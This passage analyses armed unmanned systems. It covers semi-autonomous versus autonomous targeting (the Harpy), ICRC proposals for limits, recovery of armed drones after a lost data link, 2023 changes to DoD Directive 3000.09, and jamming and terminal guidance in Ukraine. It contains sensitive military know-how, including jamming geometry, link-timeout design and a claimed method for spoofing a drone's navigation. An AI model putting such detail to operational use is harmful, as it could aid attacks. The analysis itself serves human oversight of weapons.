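The Air Force says that dynamic targeting is different from planned targeting in timing, "but not different in the substance of the steps". Staff still have to identify the target, apply the rules of engagement, verify the target's location, and check that attacking it serves the commander's objectives.

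### Any radar in the area

When a machine searches for targets and finds a new one of an approved type, this raises the question of whether the weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or what the U.S. Department of Defense calls a "specific target group", and a type of vehicle does not count as such a group.

Suppose reconnaissance finds three radars belonging to one air defence battery. A munition ordered to destroy those three is semi-autonomous. If the order is to destroy any radar of that model within 20 kilometres, the munition is autonomous, even if it has the same seeker and hits the same three radars. The difference matters if a fourth radar that nobody knew about switches on. Hitting it would be a mistake under the first order but what the commander asked for under the second. Since the seeker may be unable to tell the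 fourth radar from the others, the first order makes sense only if the search is so short and covers so small an area that the munition is unlikely to encounter a fourth.

The best-known autonomous weapon is the Harpy, an expendable aircraft from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). It flies a search pattern, detects radar transmissions that meet its criteria, and dives into the source. IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". Palladyne AI's *HARPY* page advertises that forces can launch it "without prior intelligence on the target's location".

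Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, compared the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. The HARM flies for only about four and a half minutes, so a crew has to launch it at a specific radar or waste it. They calculated that the Harpy can search for at least 2.7 hours, and CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI* puts the maximum at nine. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a loitering munition's sensor and software may be no more sophisticated than a homing missile's. But the Harpy searches for longer and over a wider area, so its crew chooses a class of radars and a region rather than a specific radar.

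An unplanned target is more likely to appear on a longer flight. For a rough calculation, suppose that unknown radars switch on in the search area at random, once every 24 hours on average. The chance that at least one switches on during a flight of *t* hours is then 1 − e^(−t/24), or about 0.3 percent for four and a half minutes, 11 percent for 2.7 hours and 31 percent for nine hours.

A seeker that detects radio transmissions can't detect a family living beside the antenna, so any judgment about bystanders has to come from what the commander knew before launch.

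### Four possible rules

An armed force could give a crew or a machine one of four rules for unplanned targets.

| Rule | What a person has judged before the attack | What may remain unjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | The whole attack, because it needs a new order | Nothing that a new order should cover, though the target may have gone |
| Ask for permission | This target in this place, on current evidence | Anything outside the camera's view; nearly everything, if the person approves by reflex |
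| Attack approved types within limits of place and time | That the type is military, and that few or no civilians are likely to be in that area during that period | Whether this object is really of that type, what destroying it would achieve, and who is beside it |
| Attack freely | That whoever or whatever picks the targets is good enough at recognising an enemy | The particular target, its surroundings and the civilian harm |

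The table describes what happens when a machine carries out the last two rules. Unlike a pilot with permission to attack any enemy radar in a valley, a Harpy with the same permission can't look at the houses around each radar and hold fire. A commander therefore shouldn't assume that an order that is safe to give a pilot is also safe to give a munition.

Permission to attack approved types doesn't cover the lorry with the mast, because nobody has approved that type. The crew would have to report it or ask for permission to attack. Under a rule to attack freely, a machine could strike the lorry because its software had classified it as hostile, although software is least likely to be reliable when classifying unfamiliar objects.

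A change of location can matter more than a change of target. Suppose a warhead endangers people within 30 metres, an area of about 2,800 square metres. If people are evenly spread, that area contains an average of 0.14 people in a district with 50 inhabitants per square kilometre, and 14 in a town with 5,000 per square kilometre. The truck's identity may be just as certain in the town as in the district, but the expected number of people in danger is a hundred times higher.

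### The case for wider permission

Some targets don't stay long enough for a slow approval. According to the Air Force, an attack may succeed only if the staff complete the targeting in minutes. Suppose mobile radars stay in one place for 20 minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that a radar is still there after *a* minutes is e^(−a/20). That chance is 78 percent if approval takes 5 minutes, 47 percent if it takes 15, and 22 percent if it takes 30.

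People can also die if the target escapes. A radar that gets away may guide a missile at the next aircraft, and the crew who would have to go back for it would also be in danger. NATO accepts that forces may have to take more risk to hit a time-sensitive target. That can reasonably mean a greater risk to their own aircraft or a greater chance of wasting a missile, but urgency doesn't change the legal limit on civilian harm.

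These are good reasons to speed up approval, but not to skip it. The Air Force recommends keeping aircraft on call, working out beforehand where targets are likely to appear, and carrying out the steps of an attack simultaneously. Rodriguez (2024), a US Army warrant officer, calls for better preparation in *Maintaining the Purpose of Targeting Products for Effective Execution in the JAGIC*. He argues that staff lose valuable targets when they treat all targeting as improvised and neglect their planning documents, because coordination then takes longer.

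NATO also lets commanders delegate the authority to approve an attack, depending on the type of target, the risk and the likely collateral damage. A junior commander who is already watching the video might answer in one minute instead of fifteen. This recovers much of the lost time while keeping a person watching the street. Delegation doesn't help where jamming cuts the link to everyone, and that situation is the best argument for a weapon like the Harpy.

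### The Red Cross's case for limits

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that people who activate an autonomous weapon don't choose the particular target, or the exact time and place of the strike. The law still requires humans to determine whether each attack is lawful, so they have to assess every possible strike in advance, "throughout the entire area and during the whole period" in which the weapon is active. Nobody can do that unless there are few possible strikes, so the ICRC wants a treaty to limit how these weapons are used.

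The first is the type of target, which the ICRC would restrict to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, because their status seldom changes and they are easier to tell from civilian objects. A munition searching for trucks that soldiers have requisitioned could easily strike a truck of the same shape carrying a fleeing family.

Limits on area and duration reduce how much can change after activation. Limits on scale restrict the number of strikes, since each one has to be worth the harm it may do. The ICRC accepts that if one attack on an air defence system targets several radars, a commander may consider what each strike contributes to the whole attack. But if the planned air raid is cancelled while the munitions are still searching, destroying a radar may achieve very little, and a munition that nobody can recall will still strike it.

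States have written numerical limits into such rules before. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if, among other conditions, each detects a single target object and can destroy itself.

The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to places without civilians and require supervision by someone who can intervene. The first condition is very strict, and an enemy could respond by placing its radars in towns. The attacker could still use a weapon with an operator, and the ICRC argues that the duty to take precautions may already require one where feasible. Where defences or jamming make using an operator impossible, the attacker would have to leave the radar alone or find another way, a real military disadvantage that supporters of the limits should acknowledge.

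### A radar at sea and a truck in a town

A munition could find an enemy warship 150 kilometres from the coast by detecting the ship's air defence radar. In this case the two arguments lead to nearly the same conclusion. The ship is dangerous to approach and may be gone in an hour, and it is a military objective by nature, in a place with few civilians. Allowing the munition to attack that type of radar within limits seems defensible, provided the commander deals with two problems.

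A radar's type doesn't reveal its owner, since a neutral navy may have bought the same radar. The Air Force treats identifying a platform's type as separate from identifying it as friend, enemy or neutral. An enemy can also make a hospital ship imitate a warship's signals, so the commander needs other evidence about which ships are in the area.

The other problem is that civilian ships move. A ferry at 40 kilometres an hour covers 108 kilometres in 2.7 hours, so to be sure that no ferry will enter the search area during a flight of that length, the commander has to know about every ferry within 108 kilometres of the area's edge. If the search lasts only half an hour, the distance is 20 kilometres. A shorter search therefore makes a limit on area much easier to enforce.

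The truck in a town falls outside nearly all of the ICRC's limits. It is a military objective only because of its cargo, other trucks look the same, and people are all around it. Speed is also a weak argument, since a crew that can keep the truck in view has time to ask. The argument would be stronger if the truck seemed about to explode at a checkpoint, but the Americans who struck the white Corolla in Kabul mistakenly believed something similar about that car.

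An air defence radar in the same town is a harder case. It is military by nature, so a rule that limited only the type of target would let a munition attack it even beside a block of flats. The limits have to apply together, and in this case a person should check the surroundings before the attack.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale would rule out even the attack at sea, because it allows weapons to select and attack targets only in defence, and only if a person can veto the attack. This rule seems too strict for a warship in empty water, but about right for most targets on land.

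### The patrol's entry for unplanned targets

On the hypothetical patrol, the target is a truck and the area contains villages, so the crew has to ask about any unplanned target. If the unplanned target is an unexpected type, the crew is allowed only to report it until an analyst has identified it.

| Field | Entry for unplanned targets |
|---|---|
| Task | Deal with any possible target outside the current authorisation, including an authorised truck that has left its approved stretch of road |
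| Person who decides | The analyst on what it is; the commander on whether to attack it, and on whether the camera may leave a target already under watch |
| Information needed | What is new (the place, the target or the kind of object); the evidence that it is military; a current wide view of its surroundings |
| Time available | Until the crew loses sight of it; a request lapses after ten minutes without an answer |
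| What the machine may do alone | Mark the object and record its position; follow it only if the camera is free |
| How to intervene | Anyone on the crew can withdraw the request; the commander can refuse it or ask for another look |
| Default behaviour | No attack; missiles stay disarmed for this target; the crew continues its existing task |
| Record kept | Video, the reason for the request, the answer, names and times, including refusals and lapsed requests |

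The rule about the camera matters because the aircraft has only one. Suppose the software marks a second truck while the sensor operator is following the first. If the camera turns away, the crew loses the unbroken view of the first truck that it needs to release a missile. The commander has to choose between the trucks before the camera moves, or the crew may not be certain about either.

Crews may also be tempted to treat an unplanned target as a planned one ("it's the same convoy") to avoid asking for authorisation again. The pilot can check by reading the existing authorisation aloud. If it doesn't cover this truck, on this stretch of road, at this time, the crew needs a new decision.

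## How is a vehicle brought home when it is armed or out of contact?

A crew that finds no target, or gets no permission to attack one, still has to bring its missiles home. This is routine while the data link works. If the link fails, the aircraft can only follow a plan that people stored on board earlier, and for hours nobody may know whether its weapons are safe.

### How does the aircraft detect a lost link?

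A control station keeps sending messages even when the pilot isn't touching the controls. Software on the aircraft records when the last valid one arrived and declares a lost link once

time now − time of last valid message > T,

where T is a limit that designers or planners choose. Only valid messages count, because an enemy's noise or forged commands shouldn't restart the clock.

A short time limit for declaring the link lost causes false alarms. Suppose the station sends one message a second and one in ten goes missing at random. If three missing messages in a row count as a lost link, there will be about three false alarms an hour. If the threshold is ten in a row, there will be about one every 350 years. Real interruptions often last longer than random losses would, for instance when a wing blocks the antenna during a turn, so even ten seconds may be too short. But a long limit leaves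 the aircraft flying without instructions, and at 300 kilometres an hour it covers five kilometres in a minute.

There is no universal time limit for a lost link. Unmanned Airspace reports that the American standards body RTCA has published guidance for civil drones whose link fails for "an unacceptably long period of time". Someone still has to decide how long that is for a particular aircraft. Planners can also set different limits for different functions. On the invented patrol, the missiles disarm after two seconds without a valid message, since a needless disarming does little harm, but the aircraft waits 30 seconds before it starts its lost-link procedure.

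An onboard timer can't detect every lost link. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), an FAA notice to air traffic controllers, defines a lost link as the failure of either the uplink, which carries commands, or the downlink, which carries data back. If only the downlink fails, commands still arrive and the timer never runs out, but the crew can't see what the aircraft is doing. One solution is for the crew to stop transmitting, so that the timer runs out and the aircraft starts its lost-link procedure.

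### What does it do next?

The details vary by aircraft, but the usual sequence is as follows.

1. **Hold course.** Many interruptions end by themselves, and level flight keeps the antenna pointing in a steady direction.
2. **Climb or turn.** With direct radio, height extends the range: over smooth ground, a two-metre mast can reach an aircraft 500 metres up at about 100 kilometres, and one 2,000 metres up at about 190. With a satellite link, turning away from whatever blocks the antenna helps more than climbing.
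3. **Wait.** The aircraft circles at an approved holding point while the crew tries to reconnect.
4. **Fly a stored route.** If the crew doesn't succeed in time, the aircraft heads for its base or another recovery point.
5. **Land or end the flight.** Another crew takes over for the landing, the aircraft lands automatically, or it comes down in a place that planners chose because nobody lives there.

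Fuel limits how long the aircraft can wait. If E is the flying time left in the tanks, H the time needed to get home and R the reserve for circling near the airfield, the longest possible wait is

W = E − H − R.

Suppose an aircraft loses its data link at the end of a patrol 600 kilometres from base, with five hours of fuel left. The flight home takes two hours in still air and the planners want a two-hour reserve, so the aircraft can wait for an hour before returning. A headwind of 100 kilometres an hour would lengthen the flight to three hours and leave no time to wait, so somebody has to keep the stored plan up to date as the wind changes.

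### Who writes the plan, and who warns air traffic control?

The US Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023) calls the stored route the emergency mission. Each unit's local rules cover the altitude at which a Reaper first flies after losing its link, but the pilot on shift is responsible for the route. The pilot has to change it to avoid bad weather, threats, high ground and restricted airspace, and the crew checks its status at least once an hour.

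On the way home, the pilot also deletes each waypoint the aircraft has passed. Otherwise an aircraft that loses its link an hour from base could turn round and fly back to the start of its stored route. The pilot keeps deleting waypoints until the whole route lies within direct radio range of the crew at the airfield, typically about 130 kilometres. That crew has its own radio, so it may be able to take over if the satellite link fails.

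Regulators and military commanders are also involved before takeoff. Applicants to fly an unmanned aircraft in American civil airspace may have to submit its lost-link procedures, according to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Operations*. In the Australian armed forces, commanders must authorise all unmanned flights and remain responsible for their safety even when the Defence Aviation Safety Authority has issued its own approval, according to its *DASR UAS*. The authority also expects planners to identify forced-landing sites, unless the aircraft can help its pilot find one during the flight.

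Some transponders, the devices that identify an aircraft on radar, alert air traffic controllers to a lost link by switching automatically to code 7400. Controllers then look up the approved procedure and coordinate other traffic so that the aircraft can follow it, as the flight-training site CFI Notebook's *Lost Link* explains. Older transponders may send the code for a failed radio instead. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations in UK Airspace* (2024) requires civil drones that need a transponder to be able to send 7400, but the UN's aviation agency had not adopted the code worldwide when Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400* appeared.

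A military aircraft may also be flying with its transponder off, so the crew has to call the controllers and tell them where the aircraft was, what it will do next and whether it is armed. For flights in controlled airspace, the US Air Force requires a working telephone in the control station as a backup.

### When the plan fails

On 13 September 2009, an American crew lost control of a Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan. The aircraft stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country, so a crewed aircraft brought it down in a remote part of the north. According to the US Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, it hit a mountainside and there were no reports of civilian injuries. Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing a New York Times report on leaked Pentagon documents, later added that the Reaper was armed and that its crew had repeatedly tried to regain control.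 The crewed aircraft was an F-15E fighter, which shot the Reaper down before it could reach Tajikistan. Harwood asked an Air Force spokesman about the cause for *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*, but he declined to speculate.

Shooting down the aircraft worked because a fighter was available in time. Suppose the patrol aircraft is flying towards a border 100 kilometres away and will cross it in 20 minutes. If controllers need three minutes to notice that it hasn't turned, and a fighter needs 15 to reach it, the commander has two minutes to decide. Planners should therefore settle before takeoff who can order the aircraft shot down and where the wreckage may fall.

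The following year, the US Navy lost contact with a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight in Maryland. The aircraft was supposed to return to base but flew 32 kilometres in the wrong direction and entered the restricted airspace around Washington, FlightGlobal reported. The operator regained control by switching to another ground station, and the Navy blamed a software anomaly. A Navy spokesman told CBS News that the aircraft had been about 40 miles from the city (*Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*). The Navy had planned for a lost link, but the planned response had a fault. Testers therefore need to cut the link deliberately, at different points on the route, before they trust the aircraft near people or with weapons.

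In a third well-known case, Iran displayed an RQ-170, an American stealth reconnaissance drone, in December 2011. Iranian officials said their forces had taken control of it electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. In one Iranian account, engineers jammed its link and then fed it false satellite navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the cause. The claimed method targets a real weakness, because an aircraft without a link relies on its own navigation and nobody can correct it. Such a trick would be harder if the aircraft compared satellite positions with its onboard motion sensors and did not land when they disagreed by too much.

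Some aircraft never return after losing their data link. A Predator carrying one Hellfire missile lost its downlink on 20 April 2009, and searchers found the wreckage the next day (US Air Force, 2009). Another lost its downlink on 13 May. Investigators presumed that it had crashed but found no crash site, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009). A third lost its satellite link in September 2017, about 16 hours into a mission. Its location was still unknown when the Air Force released its report 16 months later, according to Aviation Today's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* (2019).

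These accidents show that an armed force can lose track of an aircraft and any missile on it. The last known position and the stored route are then the best guide to where to search, so the control station should keep its own copy of the route. The accidents can't show how often stored plans fail, because an aircraft that loses its link and comes home normally seldom makes the news.

### Return, jettison or ditch?

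Landing with unused weapons is normal. The US Air Force lets Reaper crews practise landings with live weapons on board, though local commanders can forbid it. A hung weapon, one that stays on the aircraft after the crew has tried to release it, needs more caution. The crew records the position of the release and fuse switches, then sets them to safe when circumstances permit.

An armed aircraft should have a stored route that avoids towns, even if that route is longer. On the patrol, a detour around the town adds 50 kilometres, or ten minutes. The last few kilometres before the runway should also be over empty ground. After landing, the aircraft needs a parking place where its missiles don't point at people, fuel or other aircraft. If the main airfield is in a city, a more distant one may be better for an armed aircraft that has lost its data link.

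| Choice | When it makes sense | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return with the weapons | The aircraft flies normally and has fuel for a route that avoids people | A crash or accidental release near the airfield |
| Jettison them unarmed | A damaged or overloaded aircraft can't land safely with them, and the crew can see that the ground or water below is empty | Somebody finds an unexploded weapon |
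| Ditch the aircraft | It can't reach a safe landing place, or landing there would endanger people | The aircraft is lost and an enemy may recover the wreck |

Distance can determine whether an aircraft can be brought home. If only a crew with direct radio can land the aircraft, Reaper pilots must work out the last point on the route from which it has enough fuel to divert to another such crew. Units must also plan for forced landings controlled by satellite link away from their chosen diversion airfields. The Air Force gives the example of ditching an aircraft that can't reach one of those airfields.

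The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends sacrificing the vehicle rather than endangering personnel working alongside it. Villagers under the route should be given the same priority. Engineers should let operators set alternative recovery points before or during a mission, which can include places where the vehicle destroys itself or disables its weapons.

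When the data link is lost, the software shouldn't jettison anything over land, because nobody can check what is below and an aircraft that is flying normally gains little by dropping its missiles. Jettisoning might be acceptable over a closed area of sea that ships are avoiding, if the aircraft can confirm its position in more than one way.

### How can anyone tell that a missile is safe?

While the link works, the pilot is responsible for making the weapons safe. Except when deliberately releasing a weapon, a Reaper crew must stay two switch positions away from release, with both the master arm switch and the trigger off. The pilot announces each change to the master arm switch. Before or during the flight home, the crew inspects the weapon stations with the aircraft's camera.

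The camera is necessary because the screens can mislead. The Air Force warns that a Reaper's weapon displays don't clearly show whether a rack holds a certain type of bomb or is empty with its release mechanism cocked for training. A camera can usually show which is true, but it can't show the state of the electronics inside a missile.

After a link fails, the crew has only information from before the failure. Suppose the pilot arms a missile and the link drops one second later. The software should have disarmed the missile two seconds after the last valid message, but the crew has no proof that it did. The US Department of Defense has a rule that people should consider an unmanned system unsafe until they can verify a safe state. The rule explicitly covers vehicles that have been out of sight or out of contact, and the department lists a vehicle that "returns armed" among the possible results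 of a failed link.

On the patrol, the checks would follow each other as the aircraft gets closer:

1. The crew of another aircraft looks at it from a safe distance and reports whether both missiles are still there.
2. The landing crew makes contact by direct radio, reads the weapon status and sends a fresh command to disarm, even if the status is already "safe".
3. After landing, the aircraft stops well away from buildings. The landing pilot confirms that the switches are safe and the parking brake is set.
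4. Ground staff approach from the side, put safety pins in the missiles and report that both are safe.

If the landing crew can't make contact either, the third check is impossible. Ground staff then need a way to cut power to the weapons from outside the aircraft, and should treat the missiles as live until they have used it. (In Australia, the military's explosives rules apply to armed drones alongside its flight-safety rules, so both sets of specialists would have to approve such a procedure.)

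### From the mission crew to the landing crew

The mission crew usually hands the Reaper to a crew at the airfield for landing. Newer aircraft can land automatically, under the control of either crew. The US Air Force treats the handover as a critical phase of flight, during which both the pilot's and the sensor operator's seats must be occupied. The incoming pilot must know the condition of the aircraft and the control station before taking over, and remains responsible for the whole checklist even if colleagues have completed parts of it.

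The US Department of Defense wants the outgoing operator to keep control until the incoming one confirms receiving all the data needed to operate the vehicle, and only then to tell them to take over. For an armed aircraft, that data should include how many weapons are left, whether anybody tried to release one, and when the crew last saw the switches in the safe position. The mission crew should also cancel any remaining permission to attack, so that it doesn't pass to people who have never seen the target.

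It makes sense to finish the weapons check before the handover. The Air Force describes a type of launch and recovery control station that has no mission systems, so its crew may have fewer ways to examine a weapon than the mission crew.

When the link is lost, this orderly exchange is impossible because the mission crew has no control to hand over. The satellite link could also come back just as the landing crew connects by radio, and both stations would then send commands. The mission crew should therefore stop transmitting and confirm this by telephone before the landing pilot takes over. In case the telephone fails too, the two crews need to agree beforehand on a time when the mission crew will stop transmitting. On the patrol, that time is two hours after the aircraft leaves its holding point, when it should be close to the airfield.

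### Taking back smaller armed drones

Some aircraft can launch smaller drones and might have to collect them afterwards. Suppose a carrier flies at 300 kilometres an hour and releases four armed drones that fly at 150. If the carrier loses its link and heads home, the drones will be 30 kilometres behind after 12 minutes. Waiting for them would use the carrier's fuel. The drones therefore need their own recovery site and an instruction to fly there if the carrier leaves.

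The warheads are a bigger problem. A drone may have armed itself for an attack that the operator then cancelled. If the carrier takes it back, a live warhead ends up beside other warheads and a fuel tank. The risk per recovery may be small, but it accumulates over many recoveries. If drones wrongly signal that a live warhead is safe in 1 of 1,000 recoveries on average, a force that recovers 1,000 drones has a 63 percent chance of bringing at least one live warhead on board.

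A cautious rule would be to take back only drones that never armed. The others would land in an empty area, where specialists could deal with them, or destroy themselves there. The operator also has to know which drone is which. The US Department of Defense recommends giving each weapon or vehicle its own identifier, requiring arming and firing commands to refer to that identifier, and tracking every vehicle until the mission ends. The operator needs this record to know whether any weapon still has to be found.

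Operators can more easily refuse to attack a doubtful target if the drone has a safe place to land. If drones were never taken back, operators would be under the same pressure to attack as with a loitering munition.

### At sea and on the ground

A boat or ground vehicle can stop, which an aircraft can't do. The Department of Defense gives the example of a ground vehicle that loses contact and keeps rolling down a slope into people or other vehicles. A ground vehicle therefore needs brakes that engage automatically when the link fails. Stopping isn't always safe, though. An enemy can capture a stopped vehicle and children can climb on it, so its weapons should be disarmed and troops should know where to collect it. In a convoy, it may also have to leave the road before stopping to avoid trapping the vehicles behind it.

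A boat drifting in a current of four kilometres an hour travels 40 kilometres in ten hours, perhaps into a shipping lane or another country's waters. It may have to use its engine to hold its position, so it needs enough fuel for that. Returning to the ship that launched it is awkward because the ship has probably moved, and dangerous because an enemy could take over the boat and steer it into the ship, another of the department's examples. The recovery point should therefore be some distance from the ship, where sailors can identify the boat and check its weapons before it comes alongside.

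Underwater vehicles need a different test for lost contact. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a 30-second timer would run out on almost every dive. Planners can instead set times at which the vehicle must surface or exchange sound signals with its operators, and treat a missed check-in as a lost link.

### The patrol's entry for recovery

This entry covers both a normal return and a lost link. What happens to an attack already under way needs its own rules.

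| Field | Entry for recovery |
|---|---|
| Task | Bring the aircraft home, from the end of the patrol or the loss of the link until ground staff have made both missiles safe |
| Person who decides | The mission pilot until the landing pilot confirms control; after a lost link, the landing pilot, once the mission crew has stopped transmitting; the commander on ditching or shooting down the aircraft |
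| Information needed | Fuel, wind and weather; people under the route; weapons left and any failed release; the last weapon status and its age |
| Time available | 30 seconds before the procedure starts; up to 20 minutes at the holding point, less if fuel is short |
| What the machine may do alone | Disarm the missiles, follow the stored plan and avoid collisions; never arm, release or jettison a weapon |
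| How to intervene | Reconnect by satellite; take over by direct radio near the airfield; as a last resort, send a fighter |
| Default behaviour | Hold course for two minutes, circle where the troops' relay still works, fly home around the town, then circle within radio range of the airfield; if nobody connects before the fuel reserve runs low, come down in the approved empty valley |
| Record kept | Time of the last valid message, the stored route and its changes, weapon status, who had control and when, and who confirmed that each missile was safe |

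The troops using the relay still need their 90 seconds' warning before the aircraft leaves its holding point. The pilot can't send the warning over the failed satellite link, so the aircraft has to send it automatically over the relay radio.

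## May an attack continue after the link is lost?

A link can also fail during an attack, when getting the aircraft home isn't the most urgent problem. What the aircraft may do next depends on how far the crew and commander had got. In the hypothetical patrol, the link might drop while the crew is still searching the road, after the commander has authorised an attack on the truck, or while a missile is in the air.

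If nobody has chosen a target before the link is lost, there is no attack to continue. An aircraft that then fired would have to select a target itself, so it would become an autonomous weapon when nobody could supervise it. Forbidding this gives up little, since the crew had not found anything it wanted to hit.

The answer is less clear if the link is lost after the commander has chosen the truck but before the pilot has fired. The aircraft has the truck on camera and the limits of the attack in its software, so it could release a missile within those limits. But the commander's decision relied on what people could see at the time. In a three-minute outage, a truck at 60 kilometres an hour can drive the entire approved three-kilometre stretch, or stop and pick up passengers. Since the missile hasn't been released, the attack can wait until somebody has looked again. The commander's decision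 would remain sound for much longer if the target were a bunker in an empty desert.

After release, the decision cannot be postponed, because the missile will land within 30 seconds. A homing missile that never had a link continues its attack. The patrol's missile follows a laser spot, which software on the aircraft can keep on the truck or move to the diversion point. Nobody is watching either place. Diverting the missile will usually endanger fewer people, because the diversion point is a fixed field that the crew checked before launch, while the truck may be driving towards people the crew never saw. However, diverting wastes the missile and may let the truck escape.

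The software shouldn't waste a missile over a brief interruption, so on the patrol it waits five seconds for the link to return. Moving the missile clear takes another five seconds, so diversion works only if the link drops in the first 20 seconds of the flight. If it drops later, the missile might come down anywhere between the truck and the field, so the software should keep the laser on the truck. A commander may have reasons to order something else, for example if the truck is carrying a bomb towards a checkpoint. That order has to be given before the missile is released.

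### The sentence that disappeared in 2023

The US Department of Defense used to have a specific rule about lost communications. The 2012 version of its Directive 3000.09 required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if the link was degraded or lost, the system would not select and engage any target that had not been "previously selected by an authorized human operator".

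The rule restricted attacks only on targets that an operator had not selected before the link dropped. A drone could still attack a truck that its operator had already selected. The rule was one of the department's conditions for the ordinary approval process, and developers of a weapon that didn't meet those conditions could still ask senior officials to approve it.

The official 2023 text contains neither that sentence nor an equivalent. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the old version, went through the new one paragraph by paragraph in *NOTEWORTHY*, and Human Rights Watch also compared the two. Neither review mentions the omission. Scharre comments only on the changes he considers most significant, so he may have thought this one made no difference.

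The change since 2012 makes less difference than one might expect. The Department of Defense still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only what an operator has selected. A drone intended to find its own targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, and any weapon with such a mode needs senior approval unless an exemption applies. A developer would have needed the same approval in 2012.

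The old sentence had the clear advantage of specifying for engineers what the machine must not do, whereas the definition depends on what people intend. If nobody intends a drone to attack new targets, but its tracking software sometimes jumps to a different truck when the picture deteriorates, the drone is still semi-autonomous. The general rules on testing, including tests against jamming, apply to it. But testing now has to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon behaves properly, while in 2012 it had to "ensure" this. Scharre and Human Rights Watch both regard the new wording as weaker.

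The rule that a weapon must end an engagement or ask an operator doesn't fill the gap either, because it applies when the weapon can't finish within the intended limits on time and area. A lost link doesn't by itself trigger the rule, so a weapon that is inside its area with time left may continue. Human Rights Watch welcomes the addition of the area limit, because the 2012 version mentioned only time.

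Another change is that supervised weapons defending unmanned vehicles are now exempt from senior approval, which Scharre points out the 2012 version required. Supervision of these weapons ends when the link fails. Unlike the exemption for crewed vehicles, this one isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks.

Senior review is therefore the main protection left, and little is known about how well it works. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. A waiver is also easier to request now, because any one of the responsible officials can ask for it, whereas in 2012 three of them had to ask together.

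The rewrite that President Trump ordered in June 2026 could strengthen or weaken all this. His memorandum also calls for annual reviews afterwards, as CSIS notes. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would offset the risks if a revision compressed testing or curtailed human judgment. Restoring the 2012 sentence would be an easy improvement. Drones could still finish attacks that a person had started, and engineers would again have a clear requirement to test against.

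### Why links fail close to the target

In Ukraine, jamming has made the lost link an everyday problem for drone pilots, and the problem is usually worst at the end of an attack. If a jammer sits on or near the target, the drone flies towards it and away from the pilot. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If pilot and jammer transmit with equal power and similar antennas, the jammer's signal is stronger at the drone by a factor of

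(D / r)²,

where D is the distance to the pilot and r the distance to the jammer. With the pilot 10 kilometres away and the jammer 500 metres away, the factor is 400.

The ground can also block the link. Over perfectly smooth terrain, a drone 15 kilometres from a two-metre mast drops out of line of sight about five metres above the surface. Behind a hill or a row of trees, it drops out much sooner. The pilot can therefore lose the link during the drone's final dive even if nobody is jamming it.

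Onboard terminal guidance avoids both problems. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software on the drone stores what it looks like, finds the matching patch in each new picture, and steers to keep it in the centre until impact. This needs no radio link. At 100 kilometres an hour the last 500 metres take 18 seconds, long enough for someone on foot to walk 25 metres and for a car to drive 300. Marking the vehicle therefore amounts to releasing the weapon, so the pilot has to check for bystanders first, as with a homing missile.

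This appears to be the usual form of autonomy at the front. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article about Ukraine, describes full autonomy as rare. Most systems still have an operator in or on the loop, and use autonomy to hit a chosen target, navigate through jamming or avoid collisions. Just Security gives the example of the American Switchblade 600. Even earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing their data connection.

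In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used similar technology on a larger scale to attack airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopters. Operators selected the final targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal. Airfields suit this method because parked aircraft stay in place and few civilians are likely to be nearby. But according to Just Security, the drones could also identify and prioritise targets by computer vision. Operators made the final choice because of how Ukraine ran the mission as well as what the drones could do.

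Ukrainian officials credit drones of all kinds with more than 80 percent of the enemy targets destroyed by the end of 2025, The Cipher Brief reports. The figure comes from one side in the war and doesn't show how many of the drones guided themselves in the final approach. Hit rates for terminal guidance would need careful reading even from a neutral source, because a drone that locks on to the wrong truck and destroys it has still scored a hit.

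Ukraine is also trying to move its drone pilots away from the front. Since 2024 an elite Russian drone unit, Rubicon, has been attacking Ukrainian forces well behind the lines, and one brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants operators to be able to fly from anywhere in the country, and eventually wants fully autonomous drones. Remote piloting would save lives, but a longer connection has more places to fail. If a signal passes through five stages that each work independently 99 percent of the time, the whole chain works about 95 percent of the time. Pilots who fly from farther away may therefore lose contact more often, which adds to the pressure for autonomy.

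### A cable instead of a radio

Russian and Ukrainian forces also use drones that unreel a very thin glass fibre behind them as they fly. The fibre carries commands to the drone and video back as pulses of light, which radio jammers and hills don't block. A signal travels through 15 kilometres of fibre in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

For human control, a fibre-optic link is a much better answer to jamming than terminal guidance. The pilot can watch the target until impact and turn the drone away in the last second or two, so software doesn't have to take over for the final 500 metres. But the spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives or a bigger battery. The drone can't fly further than its fibre reaches, and the fibre can snag on a branch or snap. A fibre link wouldn't work for an aircraft on a 20-hour patrol.

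A cable also simplifies the rules, because a snapped fibre never reconnects and planners only have to decide what the drone does after the break. The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, including wire-guided ones, and this exclusion presumably covers fibre-optic drones too. But if software takes over when the fibre breaks, nobody is guiding the drone by hand, and it would be hard to argue that the exclusion still applies.

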